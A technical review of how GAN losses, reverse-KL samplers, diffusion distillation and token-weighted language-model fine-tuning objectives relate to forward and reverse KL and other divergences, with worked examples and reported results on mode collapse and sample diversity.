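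At any point x, real samples arrive in proportion to p(x) and generated ones in proportion to q(x). The discriminator's loss there is proportional to −p(x) log D(x) − q(x) log(1 − D(x)), which is lowest at

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}, \qquad \log\frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)} = \log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The logit of a perfect discriminator is log(p/q), the quantity that forward KL averages. A GAN can estimate it from samples alone, without needing the density, which a dataset doesn't supply.

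In the original game, the discriminator maximises the average of log D(x) over real samples plus the average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated ones, and the generator minimises the same sum. With the perfect discriminator, the sum is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|m) + \mathrm{KL}(q\|m) - \log 4, \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}q.$$

The two KL terms add up to twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence with λ = ½, so the generator minimises that divergence. The divergence can't exceed log 2, because m is always at least half of p and half of q. Early in training, when generated images look nothing like the data, small changes to the generator leave the divergence near this maximum, so the gradient almost vanishes.

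Most GANs therefore use the non-saturating generator loss, which is the average of −log D(x) over generated samples. Both losses favour samples with a higher D(x), but their slopes differ. If the discriminator gives a sample a 0.001 probability of being real, the slope with respect to the discriminator's logit has a size of 0.001 under the original loss and 0.999 under the non-saturating one.

### The divergence behind the non-saturating loss

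Shannon and colleagues prove that the non-saturating loss changes which divergence the generator minimises. Goodfellow describes the loss as a heuristic meant only to keep the gradient strong.

Their argument is simple if we follow one generated sample. Let u = p(x)/q(x). For any smooth f-divergence and a perfect discriminator, training moves the sample in the direction in which log u rises fastest, with a pull proportional to u²f''(u). The pull determines f'', which determines the divergence, so two losses with the same pull at every u minimise the same divergence.

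The non-saturating change divides the pull by u. We can see this in the original game, where the slope with respect to the logit goes from D = u/(1 + u) to 1 − D = 1/(1 + u). Applying the same change to other divergences gives the following results, with each divergence scaled so that all of them agree close to the target:

| Original divergence | Its pull | Pull after the change | Divergence then minimised |
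| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jensen–Shannon | 2u/(1 + u) | 2/(1 + u) | softened reverse KL |
| Forward KL | u | 1 | reverse KL |
| Reverse KL | 1 | 1/u | Neyman χ² |

Shannon and colleagues call 4 KL(½p + ½q ‖ p) softened reverse KL. It is four times the reverse KL, with the model q replaced by an equal mixture of q and the target p. Arjovsky and Bottou had earlier written the non-saturating objective as KL(q‖p) minus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which equals 2 KL(½p + ½q ‖ p). They worried that the minus sign pushes the two distributions apart, but the expression is never negative and is zero only when q equals p.

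The result was easy to miss because all these losses have the same solution if the generator can match the target. In *f-GAN*, Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016) extended the adversarial game to any f-divergence and recommended the non-saturating change for other f-divergences too. In the published version, they argued that the change preserves the stationary point because it only rescales each sample's gradient by p/q, which equals one at that point. Shannon and colleagues reply that p/q equals one everywhere only if the generator has matched the target, which a misspecified generator never does.

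They checked this with a single Gaussian as the generator and a mixture of two Gaussians as the target. The original loss took the generator approximately to the minimum of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the non-saturating loss took it to the minimum of softened reverse KL. Large GANs follow the theory less closely, because their discriminators are imperfect and keep changing.

### Tail weights

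Shannon and colleagues classify divergences by their tail weights (L, R), where f''(u) is proportional to u^(−L) as u approaches zero and to u^(R−3) as u approaches infinity. L measures how strongly the divergence penalises stray samples, where the model far exceeds the target, and R how strongly it penalises missed modes, where the target far exceeds the model. Each penalty is bounded if its weight is below 2.

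The last two columns below give the penalty in two simple cases. In the first, 10% of the model's samples fall where the target is zero. In the second, the model omits modes holding 10% of the target's probability. The model is otherwise correct in both cases, and the scaling is the same as before.

| Divergence | L | R | 10% astray | 10% omitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward KL | 1 | 2 | 0.105 | infinite |
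| Reverse KL | 2 | 1 | infinite | 0.105 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1 | 1 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| Jeffreys (mean of the two KLs) | 2 | 2 | infinite | infinite |
| Softened reverse KL | 2 | 0 | infinite | 0.067 |
| Neyman χ² | 3 | 0 | infinite | 0.056 |

The Jensen–Shannon and Jeffreys divergences are both symmetric, so neither is "mode-seeking" or "mode-covering". Jensen–Shannon tolerates both missing modes and samples unlike the data, while Jeffreys penalizes both heavily. Softened reverse KL, the divergence behind the usual GAN loss, resembles reverse KL but penalizes the omission of a small mode even less. Training with this loss therefore does little to make a GAN recover a small mode it has missed.

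### Goodfellow's two objections

By 2016, Goodfellow doubted that the divergence explains either why GANs produce sharp images or why they miss modes, though he had once shared the view that it explains the sharpness. One reason was that GANs trained towards forward KL still produced sharp images and kept only a few modes. The other was that GANs often generate fewer modes than they can represent, whereas reverse KL favours as many of the target's modes as the model can represent.

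The first objection relies on the f-GAN experiments, so its strength depends on which generator loss they used. If the "forward KL" runs used the non-saturating loss, they approximately minimised reverse KL, and we would expect them to drop modes.

Nowozin and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture of two by following the gradient of the unmodified GAN objective. Forward KL gave a mean of 1.03 and a standard deviation of 1.82, close to the exact optimum of 1.01 and 1.83. Reverse KL gave a mean of 1.56 and a standard deviation of 1.64, so the fitted Gaussian was narrower and closer to the heavier mode. This shows that a GAN can follow the chosen direction of KL when the problem is small and training uses the unmodified objective.

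The f-GAN paper doesn't specify the generator loss for its image experiments, saying only that the non-saturating change was also useful for other divergences. Its visual evidence is 16 generated classrooms for each of three objectives, all about equally realistic. Sixteen pictures can show that a model produces sharp images, but they reveal little about how many kinds of classroom it can produce.

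Nowozin and colleagues also trained models on handwritten digits and estimated the log-likelihood of test images from generated samples. The model labelled forward KL scored 416 nats and the one labelled reverse KL scored 319. This ordering doesn't show which losses the models minimized. With the non-saturating change, the losses would be reverse KL and Neyman χ² respectively, and reverse KL would still penalize missed modes more heavily. The scores are also noisy, since the objectives listed as "Jensen–Shannon" and "GAN" scored 367 and 305 even though they differ only by a constant and have identical gradients.

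Goodfellow's first objection is therefore unproven. The images would be evidence against the divergence as an explanation only if the forward KL runs had used the unmodified loss.

His conclusion could still be right, because even the unmodified loss may fail to cover modes in practice. Under forward KL, a sample's pull is u, so a rare sample in a neglected mode has a very large pull. Suppose a mode holds half of the target's probability but receives one in a million generated samples. The pull there is 500,000, but very few batches contain such a sample. Goodfellow notes that a few samples dominate the gradient in this version of the game, so the gradient is very noisy. Ordinary maximum likelihood avoids the problem by drawing its samples from the data.

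A GAN can avoid blur without a special divergence. Its generator can map different noise values to different sharp images, so it doesn't have to average them as a fixed-variance Gaussian output does. Goodfellow suggests that the difference in sharpness between GANs and variational autoencoders may come from the kinds of model people train with each method.

### What the training game adds

The second, stronger objection is that softened reverse KL is zero only when the generator matches the whole target, so a generator that could produce every mode but produces only one has not reached the minimum.

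Shannon and colleagues trained a GAN on handwritten digits, using reverse KL for the generator, and it produced only variations of the digit 1. The discriminator gave real images of the other nine digits scores indicating that the generator almost never made them. But the generator's gradient depends only on the discriminator's slope at generated samples, which were all 1s. Shannon and colleagues suggest that the generator missed the other digits because the optimisation is difficult and because reverse KL penalises missed modes only lightly.

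Goodfellow attributes the missing variety to the order in which the two networks are optimized. The proof that the generator recovers the data distribution assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum for each generator. If the generator instead reaches its optimum against a fixed discriminator, it maps every noise value to the output that the discriminator rates most real. The discriminator then learns to reject that output, the generator moves to another, and this cycle may continue indefinitely. Goodfellow reproduces an experiment by Metz and others in which a generator cycled through the modes of a Gaussian mixture, producing one at a time.

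A simpler game shows why training can fail to settle. One player controls x and tries to lower the product xy, while the other controls y and tries to raise it. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0, but if both players follow their gradients in very small steps, they circle it at a constant distance. Minimising a fixed divergence with small enough steps can't produce such a cycle, because the divergence would have to keep falling.

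Two remedies directly change the game between the generator and the discriminator. Unrolled GANs compute the generator's gradient through several future discriminator updates, so that the generator accounts for the discriminator's response. Metz and others found that ten or fewer updates noticeably reduced mode dropping, although at the time they had not scaled the method to large image collections. Minibatch features let the discriminator compare a sample with the rest of its batch, so it can detect a lack of variety.

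GANs trained with the usual non-saturating loss do not always drop modes severely either. Shannon and colleagues examined StyleGAN, a face generator trained with this loss and a penalty on the discriminator's gradient. The discriminator easily distinguished most real images from generated ones, but its scores showed no large group of real faces that the generator almost never produced. This is weaker evidence than a direct count of modes, because the discriminator may miss gaps, and faces may not form well-separated modes.

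The softened reverse KL explains why a GAN can omit part of its target distribution with only a small penalty. We need training dynamics to explain why it omits more than its limited capacity requires, why the omitted modes sometimes change during training, and why a generator can stay collapsed after the discriminator has detected the collapse.

### Samplers for known energy functions

Models that minimise reverse KL can lose variety even without adversarial training. In physics and chemistry, the target is often a Boltzmann distribution, p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, where E(x) is the energy of a configuration and Z is an unknown constant. A neural sampler is a generator trained to produce configurations with the right probabilities. Because E is known, the sampler can be trained to minimise reverse KL directly.

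He et al. compared such samplers on a two-dimensional mixture of 40 Gaussians, and those trained with ordinary reverse KL missed most of the modes. On a 32-part target with 2³² modes, a sampler trained this way covered only one of the modes visible in a plot of two dimensions. Its samples still had better energies than those of the competing methods, so ranking the samplers by energy alone would have put the collapsed one first.

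Their remedy, reverse diffusive KL, compares noisy versions of the two distributions at several noise levels:

$$\sum_t w(t)\,\mathrm{KL}(q_t\|p_t).$$

Here q_t and p_t are the model and target after scaling and adding Gaussian noise of level t, and w(t) is a positive weight. The sum is zero only when q equals p, so adding noise doesn't change the ideal solution. High noise levels merge the modes, as in the two-mode example, which lets the sampler find new ones. Low levels keep it accurate around the modes it has already found.

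The gradient depends on the scores of both noisy distributions. A network trained on the sampler's output estimates the score of q_t. This network usually gets 50 to 100 updates for each update of the sampler. The score of p_t is harder to obtain because there are no samples from the target. For each noisy point, the method uses a Markov chain to draw clean configurations that could have produced it, then averages over them.

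On the 40 Gaussians, the new sampler covered all the modes. The average log density of its samples under the target was −7.21, compared with −6.85 for true samples, and −8.33 and −10.74 for two established methods that also covered every mode. It drew 1,000 samples from the 32-part target in about 0.01 seconds, while a diffusion-based method took 7.2 seconds. But it did not capture a system of 55 interacting particles well, and training on two smaller particle systems could become unstable near convergence. The generator has no computable density, so reweighting the samples can't correct its errors.

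High noise gives the model a direction towards a missing mode, but it also reduces the penalty for missing it. Suppose the target is our equal mixture centred at −3 and +3, and the model matches only the mode at +3. Its reverse KL is 0.69 nats. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 3 to both distributions, the reverse KL falls to about 0.31, and with a standard deviation of 10 it falls to about 0.04. The result therefore depends on the weights w(t) and on whether the model can still reach the missing mode.

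### Distribution matching distillation

Distribution matching distillation (DMD) applies nearly the same objective to image and video generators. A diffusion model may need 50 or more steps to make a sample. DMD uses such a model as the teacher and trains a student to make a sample in a few steps, often four or fewer. *DistillAlign* (2026) gives the DMD objective as a weighted average of reverse KL over noise levels, with the teacher's distribution as the target.

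In each training step, the student generates an image and the method adds noise to it. The teacher gives the score of its noisy distribution at that point, and a second network, trained continually on the student's images, gives the score of the student's noisy distribution. The teacher's score minus the student's is the direction in which log(p/q) rises fastest, and training moves the student's output that way.

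The two scores thus replace the discriminator, since together they estimate the slope of the same log ratio. Apart from the weighting of noise levels, every sample has a pull of 1, as in the reverse KL row of the earlier table. The teacher can supply both scores and samples, but DMD's basic loss doesn't use the teacher's samples, so a mode the student doesn't generate affects training only through the noise.

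Zhang and colleagues, who developed a method called CoDMD, measured the effect on Wan 2.1, a text-to-video model. The 1.3-billion-parameter teacher took 270 seconds per video, and the four-step DMD student took 11. On VBench, a standard set of video tests, the student's total score was 83.4 against the teacher's 83.7, and its visual quality score was slightly higher than the teacher's. But its videos had too little motion. Its motion score, called dynamic degree, dropped sharply during training and ended at 71.1, compared with 86.1 for CoDMD.

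Zhang and colleagues interpret the decline in motion as mode collapse. It is indirect evidence, since dynamic degree measures movement within each video, and a model could score well by producing the same lively video every time. The teacher may account for some of the lost variety too. DMD usually imitates a teacher that uses classifier-free guidance, which is itself less varied than the unguided model. (Zhang and colleagues used a guidance scale of 3.5 for all their training.)

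### Restoring variety in distilled models

CoDMD adds a comparison between samples. It measures the similarity between videos in a batch and between frames within each video, then trains the student to match the similarities implied by the teacher's predictions. This is meant to counter mode collapse, since a student stuck in one mode produces samples that are too close together. If the teacher has K equally likely modes, two of its samples come from different modes with probability 1 − 1/K. With ten modes, that is 90% of pairs, whereas a collapsed student produces no such pairs.

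The implementation is less direct than this argument suggests, because the teacher makes its predictions on noisy copies of the student's own videos. If the student never produces a mode, the comparison may carry little information about it. Zhang and colleagues also argue that DMD neglects relations between frames because it corrects each pixel separately. This is only partly convincing, since the score at one pixel depends on the whole video, and exact reverse KL between whole videos is zero only if the relations between frames also match.

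Adding both terms raised the VBench total from 83.4 to 84.5, and 25 evaluators preferred CoDMD's videos to DMD's in 81.8% of comparisons. Comparing only videos within a batch raised dynamic degree from 71.1 to 83.1. Comparing only frames raised it to 93.3 but lowered the score for matching the prompt by 2.0 points. Giving both terms ten times as much weight lowered the VBench total to 82.7, below plain DMD.

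*sDMD* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds an optimal transport term, which measures how far a batch of student samples must move to match a batch from the target. A missing mode increases this distance because some student samples must move to reach it. With two to four sampling steps on FLUX.1-dev, Qwen-Image-20B and Wan 2.1-14B, the method gave more varied samples than DMD2, a later version of DMD. It also outperformed earlier distillation methods on tests of quality and prompt following.

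DMD2 adds a GAN loss on real data. *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) considers this only a partial remedy, because adversarial training is unstable and the real data affect the student only through the discriminator. *Adversarial Distribution Matching for Diffusion Distillation Towards Efficient Image and Video Synthesis* (2025) argues that such additions offset the mode-seeking term without removing it, and replaces the fixed divergence with one that a discriminator learns. The learned divergence may still be mode-seeking, since Shannon and colleagues' result shows that a discriminator can serve either a mode-seeking or a mode-covering objective, depending on the generator's loss.

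Another option is to change the f-divergence, which changes how strongly each sample influences training. *FVGen* (2025) uses a softened reverse KL to distil a video model, on the grounds that it penalises dropped modes more than reverse KL does. That is hard to reconcile with the divergence of the same name defined by Shannon and colleagues. Their penalty for omitting 10% of the target is 0.067 nats, compared with 0.105 for reverse KL, and it becomes the larger of the two only when the model omits more than about four fifths of the target. A divergence with a heavier right tail would be a more natural choice for a student that drops modes.

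*A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) defines diversity as how much the output for a fixed prompt changes with the initial noise. Correcting only the first sampling step restores this diversity, which suggests that the later steps can still produce varied images when they start from varied states. In such a student, the missing variety comes more from a first step that responds too weakly to the noise than from an inability to render certain images.

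## Combining forward and reverse objectives in language models

Forward KL is lenient about stray samples and reverse KL is lenient about missing modes, so an obvious remedy is to minimise both at once:

$$h\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) + (1-h)\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p), \qquad 0 < h < 1.$$

The mixing ratio h sets the weight of forward KL in the sum of the two divergences. A serious error of either kind raises the sum, because at least one term penalises it. Suppose a mode has 10% of the target's probability, but the model gives it a probability of one in a million. Forward KL is then 1.06 nats, but reverse KL is only 0.105. If instead 1% of the model's samples fall where the target has a billionth of its probability, reverse KL is about 0.15 nats and forward KL only 0.01. If the model omits a mode entirely, or puts any samples where the target is zero, the sum is infinite for every h between 0 and 1.

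A misspecified model still can't avoid both errors. For example, if we fit a single Gaussian to our usual target with modes at −3 and +3, the best fit with h = ½ has mean 0 and a variance of about 8, compared with 10 under forward KL alone.

| Region | Target | Forward KL | Equal mixture of both KLs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between −1 and 1 | 2.3% | 24.8% | 27.6% |
| From 1 to 5 on either side | 95.4% | 63.8% | 64.7% |
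| Beyond 5 on either side | 2.3% | 11.4% | 7.7% |

Adding reverse KL moves some probability from the outer tails into the gap between the modes. The reverse term favours a narrower Gaussian, while the forward term keeps it covering both modes, so it shrinks towards the centre. The best fit moves to a single mode only when the weight on forward KL falls below roughly 2.5%.

### Other divergences between forward and reverse KL

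The equally weighted average of forward and reverse KL is the Jeffreys divergence (some authors use the sum, which has the same minimiser). The generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence also interpolates between the two KLs. It compares p and q with their mixture, weighted λ and 1 − λ. Since the mixture is never zero where p or q is positive, the divergence can't exceed −λ log λ − (1 − λ) log(1 − λ), which is log 2 when λ = ½. Huszár points out that a GAN can approximate it for other values of λ if the discriminator is trained on unequal numbers of real and generated samples.

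A third route is the alpha family that Minka used to compare inference methods. For distributions that add up to one,

$$D_\alpha(p,q) = \frac{1-\sum_x p(x)^\alpha q(x)^{1-\alpha}}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

It approaches reverse KL as α goes to 0 and forward KL as α goes to 1.

| Objective | Forward KL at | Reverse KL at | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted KL sum | h = 1 | h = 0 | none |
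| Generalised Jensen–Shannon (rescaled at the ends) | λ → 0 | λ → 1 | at most log 2 |
| Alpha, 0 < α < 1 | α → 1 | α → 0 | 1/(α(1 − α)) |

The weighted sum and the bounded divergences therefore treat large errors in opposite ways.

Minka's two binary variables, which always agree in the target but are independent in the model, show how much this matters. Every such model either produces mixed pairs, which makes reverse KL infinite, or drops a mode, which makes forward KL infinite. The weighted sum is therefore infinite for all of them and can't rank them. The alpha family can, and Minka's solution gives these probabilities after normalisation:

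| α | Mixed pairs (target 0%) | Both variables 0 (target 25%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37.5% | 6.3% |
| 0.75 | 27.1% | 2.6% |
| 0.6 | 6.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 or less | 0% | 0% |

As α falls, the impossible pairs disappear, but so does the smaller mode. Minka concludes that none of these approximations is inherently better, and that the choice depends on which properties of the target one wants to keep.

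### Reverse cross-entropy without the entropy term

For text there is a more basic obstacle, which is that nobody can compute how probable a newly generated passage is under the distribution of human writing. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MIXCE*, tried to get around this for language models. They started from a slightly simpler objective that mixes cross-entropies instead of KLs:

$$h\,H(p,q) + (1-h)\,H(q,p).$$

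The forward half is ordinary maximum likelihood. The reverse half is reverse KL without its entropy term. On its own, it would make the model always produce the most probable text, because average surprisal can't be lower than that of the most probable text.

Zhang and colleagues drop the entropy term because, they argue, forward cross-entropy can prevent this collapse instead. It becomes infinite when the model never gives an answer that people do give.

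The replacement prevents collapse, but it isn't exact. If the model is free to take any distribution, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$q(x) = \frac{h\,p(x)}{\mu - (1-h)\log p(x)},$$

where μ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The denominator is larger for improbable outcomes, so the best model gives them too little probability. If the target is 90% and 10%, the best model is 96.8% and 3.2% at h = 0.5, and 90.2% and 9.8% at h = 0.99. The weighted KL sum has no such bias, because both of its terms are zero at q = p.

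### A test with a known target

Zhang and colleagues first tested the idea on a target they knew exactly, a bigram model. Each word in such a model depends only on the one before it, so a table of transition probabilities describes the model completely. They filled the table either at random, with 10%, 50% or 90% of the entries set to zero, or from word pairs counted in 5,000 web texts. Vocabularies ranged from 20 to 1,000 words. A small neural network then learned the table from 50,000 sampled sequences.

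They compared six objectives, choosing h on validation data where an objective needed it. Overall error is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learned and true distributions of the next word. They also measured the average probability that the network gave to a next word that the target never produces. With 1,000 words and the table from web text, the results were:

| Objective | Overall error | Probability per impossible word |
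| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward KL (maximum likelihood) | 0.0810 | 0.000150 |
| Reverse KL | 0.330 | 0.000006 |
| Weighted sum of both KLs | 0.0750 | 0.000117 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.302 | 0.000019 |
| Mixed cross-entropies, target known | 0.0744 | 0.000114 |
| Mixed cross-entropies, approximated | 0.0794 | 0.000142 |

The small probabilities in the last column add up. If 900 of the 1,000 words can't come next and their probabilities average 0.00015, together they receive 13.5% of the total.

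Both exact mixtures improved on maximum likelihood by both measures. Reverse KL put the least probability on impossible words but had four times the overall error. Training probably caused much of this failure, because reverse KL did badly even with 20 words. With 20 words and half the entries set to zero, its error was 0.136, compared with 0.0007 for maximum likelihood. Training with the objectives that sample from the model also required replacing discrete words with a continuous approximation, so that gradients could pass through the sampling step.

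The best mixtures contained very little of the reverse objective. For the exact mixture of cross-entropies, h = 0.99, the highest value tested, performed best on validation in all 20 settings. For the weighted KL sum, 0.99 performed best in 15 settings and 0.9 in the other five. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues replaced zero probabilities in the target with 10⁻³⁰ to keep the loss finite. An impossible word then adds about 69 nats to the reverse loss, so even a 1% weight on the reverse objective penalises it noticeably. For cross-entropies, a high h also limits the bias towards probable outcomes.

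### From reverse cross-entropy to a token weight

With real text the target's probabilities are unknown, so Zhang and colleagues approximated the reverse term. Minimising reverse cross-entropy means maximising the average of log p(x) over the model's samples. Their first step replaces log p(x) with p(x):

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log p(x)] \;\to\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[p(x)] = \sum_x q(x)\,p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[q(x)].$$

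The last expression is the average probability that the model gives to human text. Estimating it requires only a dataset, because the unknown density no longer appears. Its gradient is the average of q(x)∇log q(x) over human texts, which is the maximum likelihood gradient with each text weighted by its probability under the model.

That probability is a product over all the tokens in the text. If each of 500 tokens has a probability of 0.1, the product is 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, too small for a computer's ordinary arithmetic. The second step therefore weights each token by its own probability instead. After adding the forward term, training follows

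$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\sum_t \bigl[h + (1-h)\,q(x_t|x_{<t})\bigr]\,\nabla \log q(x_t|x_{<t}).$$

This takes as little compute as maximum likelihood, and the only change is that each token is weighted by h + (1 − h)q. At h = 0.1, a token the model gives a probability of 0.9 counts about eight times as much as one it gives 0.01, and at h = 0.5, about twice as much.

Zhang and colleagues call this self-reinforcing because it strengthens choices in which the model is already confident. They justify it by noting that GPT-2 Large assigns a higher probability on average to human text than to its own samples, so moving towards more probable tokens moves the model towards human text, at least at first. Too much self-reinforcement leads to repetitive loops.

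### GPT-2 with and without truncation

In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues finetuned three sizes of GPT-2 on 50,000 texts each from Wikipedia, web pages and amateur stories. They then gave the models the first 50 tokens of a text and had them continue it by sampling without truncation. They measured quality mainly with Mauve, which compares the distributions of human and generated texts and is 1 when the two distributions match. The table shows results for the 774-million-parameter model, with maximum likelihood first in each pair and the mixed objective second.

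| | Wikipedia | Web pages | Stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity on human text | 18.2 / 23.4 | 14.1 / 14.7 | 22.0 / 21.0 |
| Mauve, plain sampling | 0.75 / 0.95 | 0.81 / 0.94 | 0.87 / 0.94 |
| Mauve, tuned top-p | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.87 / 0.94 | 0.89 / 0.94 |
| Best p for top-p | 0.87 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Human judgements in favour | 85 / 135 | 79 / 139 | 119 / 111 |

Perplexity usually got worse, as expected when the loss departs from maximum likelihood. On Wikipedia, the increase amounted to 0.25 nats per token. But Mauve improved in all nine combinations of model size and dataset.

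Tuning top-p sampling can achieve much of this improvement without retraining. Averaged over the nine combinations, the mixed objective led by 0.11 in Mauve under plain sampling (0.93 against 0.82). After Zhang and colleagues tuned top-p, the lead fell to about 0.01, although it remained at 0.05 to 0.07 for the largest model on web pages and stories. The mixed objective did best with p = 0.99, which truncates almost nothing. This suggests that training had already removed much of the tail.

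The human evaluation does not settle the comparison with top-p, because all the texts came from plain sampling, the weakest way to use the maximum likelihood model. Three people judged each of 105 pairs per dataset. They clearly preferred the mixed objective on two datasets but showed no preference for it on stories. All three judges agreed on only 20% to 24% of the pairs.

Zhang and colleagues report that Mauve can be sensitive to trivial changes in formatting. When they added a line break to the end of every text in a set, the score between the original and altered sets fell below 0.01. They therefore also compared randomly chosen fragments of equal length. On Wikipedia, the large models then both scored 0.93, so the original gap of 0.20 seems to reflect the length or endings of the texts more than their content. On web pages and stories, the mixed objective kept a lead of up to 0.02. The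 judges read excerpts of similar length and still preferred the mixed objective on Wikipedia, so the improvement there isn't just an artefact of the score.

### What the approximation loses

Replacing log p with p removes the severe penalty that made the reverse direction attractive. Suppose two possible next tokens have true probabilities of 0.001 and zero. The second is infinitely worse under reverse cross-entropy, but the approximation reduces the difference between them to 0.001.

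The approximation also never uses text generated by the model. Zhang and colleagues make this explicit in a later derivation of the same token weight, where they replace model-written contexts with human-written ones. So a model gets no direct correction when it writes something implausible and continues from it.

The remaining loss sharpens the model. Since q∇log q is the gradient of q, the loss on each real token is −h log q − (1 − h)q. If two tokens follow a context with probabilities 60% and 40%, a model that can represent any distribution minimises this loss by assigning them 65% and 35% when h = 0.5, and 84% and 16% when h = 0.1. The loss can therefore help a model that is too spread out, but it would make a perfect model worse.

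The bigram experiments suggest that the approximated objective often helps only slightly. Its overall error was within 1% of maximum likelihood's in 10 of the 20 settings, and its best improvement was about 9%. Both exact mixtures usually did better, so the approximation lost much of their advantage.

No single mixing ratio, h, works everywhere. For the approximated objective, the best h was 0.9 or more with a 20-word vocabulary, but between 0.1 and 0.5 with 1,000 words. A larger vocabulary usually means smaller token probabilities, which weaken the reverse term unless h falls too. For GPT-2, the best value was 0.1 on Wikipedia, 0.3 to 0.5 on web pages and 0.5 to 0.7 on stories. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that searching for h would take too much computation in pretraining. They also found that their models still got stuck in loops when always choosing the most probable token.

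### Total variation distance

Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, arrived at a similar token weight from a different divergence. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|.$$

Total variation distance is never more than 1. It is 0.1 for a model that places 10% of its samples outside the target distribution but is otherwise right, and also 0.1 for a model that omits 10% of the target. Ji and colleagues wanted a limited penalty like this so that the model could ignore a few bad training examples, which maximum likelihood forces it to cover.

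Computing the distance requires p, which is unknown, so they again needed an approximation. They first bounded the distance between distributions over whole texts by a sum of distances between next-token distributions. Then they replaced each of p's next-token distributions with a one-hot distribution, which puts all its probability on the token observed in the data. The distance from q to that distribution is 1 minus the probability q gives the observed token, and its average is an upper bound on the true distance.

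Minimising this bound doesn't minimise the distance. Suppose the target gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%. A perfect model has a distance of 0 but a bound of 0.48, while a model that always picks the first token has a distance of 0.40 and a bound of 0.40, so minimising the bound favours the second model. The bound is another form of the reverse term in Zhang and colleagues' approximation, since both reward the average probability of the observed token.

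Ji and colleagues moderate it by mixing the one-hot distribution with the model's own. Their method, TaiLr, weights each token by

$$\frac{q}{\gamma+(1-\gamma)q}.$$

At γ = 0 this is maximum likelihood, and at γ = 1 the weight is q. In between, γ acts roughly as a threshold. With γ = 0.1, a token with probability 0.5 has a weight of 0.91, and a token with probability 0.01 has a weight of 0.09. The weight h + (1 − h)q, by contrast, never falls below h.

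In a synthetic test, Ji and colleagues used a small network trained on image captions as the target and sampled 10,000 captions from it. The perplexity of generated captions under the target was 31.6 with maximum likelihood and 26.9 with TaiLr. Perplexity on held-out captions also improved slightly, from 22.6 to 22.4, so TaiLr produced better samples without losing coverage. The held-out improvement is surprising because maximum likelihood directly optimizes perplexity. It may mean that down-weighting improbable tokens reduced overfitting to a small dataset.

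TaiLr also beat maximum likelihood on real tasks. In German-to-English translation, it raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 34.3 to 35.1. In story writing, it raised Mauve from 56 to 65 on a scale of 100. All methods in the story task used top-p at 0.95, so truncation differences can't explain the gain. But the best γ was about 0.1 for translation and about 0.00001 for stories, so the objective still needs tuning for each task, over an even wider range.

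Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, later proved that TaiLr's optimum is not the target. For a vocabulary of V tokens it is

$$q(x) = \frac{(1-\gamma+V\gamma)\,p(x)-\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

provided that no probability comes out negative. Tokens more probable than 1/V gain and the rest lose. TaiLr thus subtracts a constant from every probability and rescales the result, which resembles truncation built into training.

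### Token weights since 2025

Recent work on finetuning often drops the forward term altogether. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposed Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which weights each token by q alone. This is the objective of Zhang and colleagues at h = 0, but the paper derives it from reinforcement learning. The maximum likelihood gradient contains a factor of 1/q when it is written as an average over the model's own samples. Multiplying by q cancels this factor, which would otherwise become huge for improbable tokens.

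Wu and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 worked solutions and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems. They report that its average accuracy rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with maximum likelihood and to 31.6% with Dynamic Fine-Tuning. They sampled the answers at a temperature of 1, so part of the larger gain may have come from sharpening the model's distribution during training, an effect that a lower temperature or truncation can also produce at sampling time.

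Mathematics also suits the method, because a solver needs one correct answer and not a representative variety of them. Zhang and colleagues had warned that the weight q alone would eventually leave a model able to produce only its most probable text. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, prove this for single tokens. If each training step reaches its optimum, it multiplies the model's distribution by the data's and rescales:

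$$q_{k+1}(x) \propto p(x)\,q_k(x).$$

After k steps, the model's distribution is proportional to its starting distribution times p^k, where p is the data distribution. If two tokens are split 60:40 in the data and start with equal probability in the model, the model's split becomes 69:31 after two steps and 98:2 after ten. In the limit, the most common token in the data gets all the probability. This is consistent with their measurements, in which entropy fell sharply under Dynamic Fine-Tuning and far less under maximum likelihood.

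*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes the same feedback loop at the level of whole examples, where training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data, and adds a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. *PriFT* (2026) takes the weights from a frozen copy of the original model, so they can't reinforce themselves. The optimum is then a fixed product of the data's distribution and the frozen model's. Hu and colleagues also use a frozen copy but give it the correct answer, which puts more weight on tokens that make this answer likelier.

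The table shows how far several of these weights sharpen a 60:40 choice if the model can take any distribution.

| Objective | Token weight | Best model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum likelihood | 1 | 60:40 |
| Mixed cross-entropies, h = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5q | 65:35 |
| TaiLr, γ = 0.5 | q/(0.5 + 0.5q) | 80:20 |
| Mixed cross-entropies, h = 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.9q | 84:16 |
| Dynamic Fine-Tuning | q | 100:0 |

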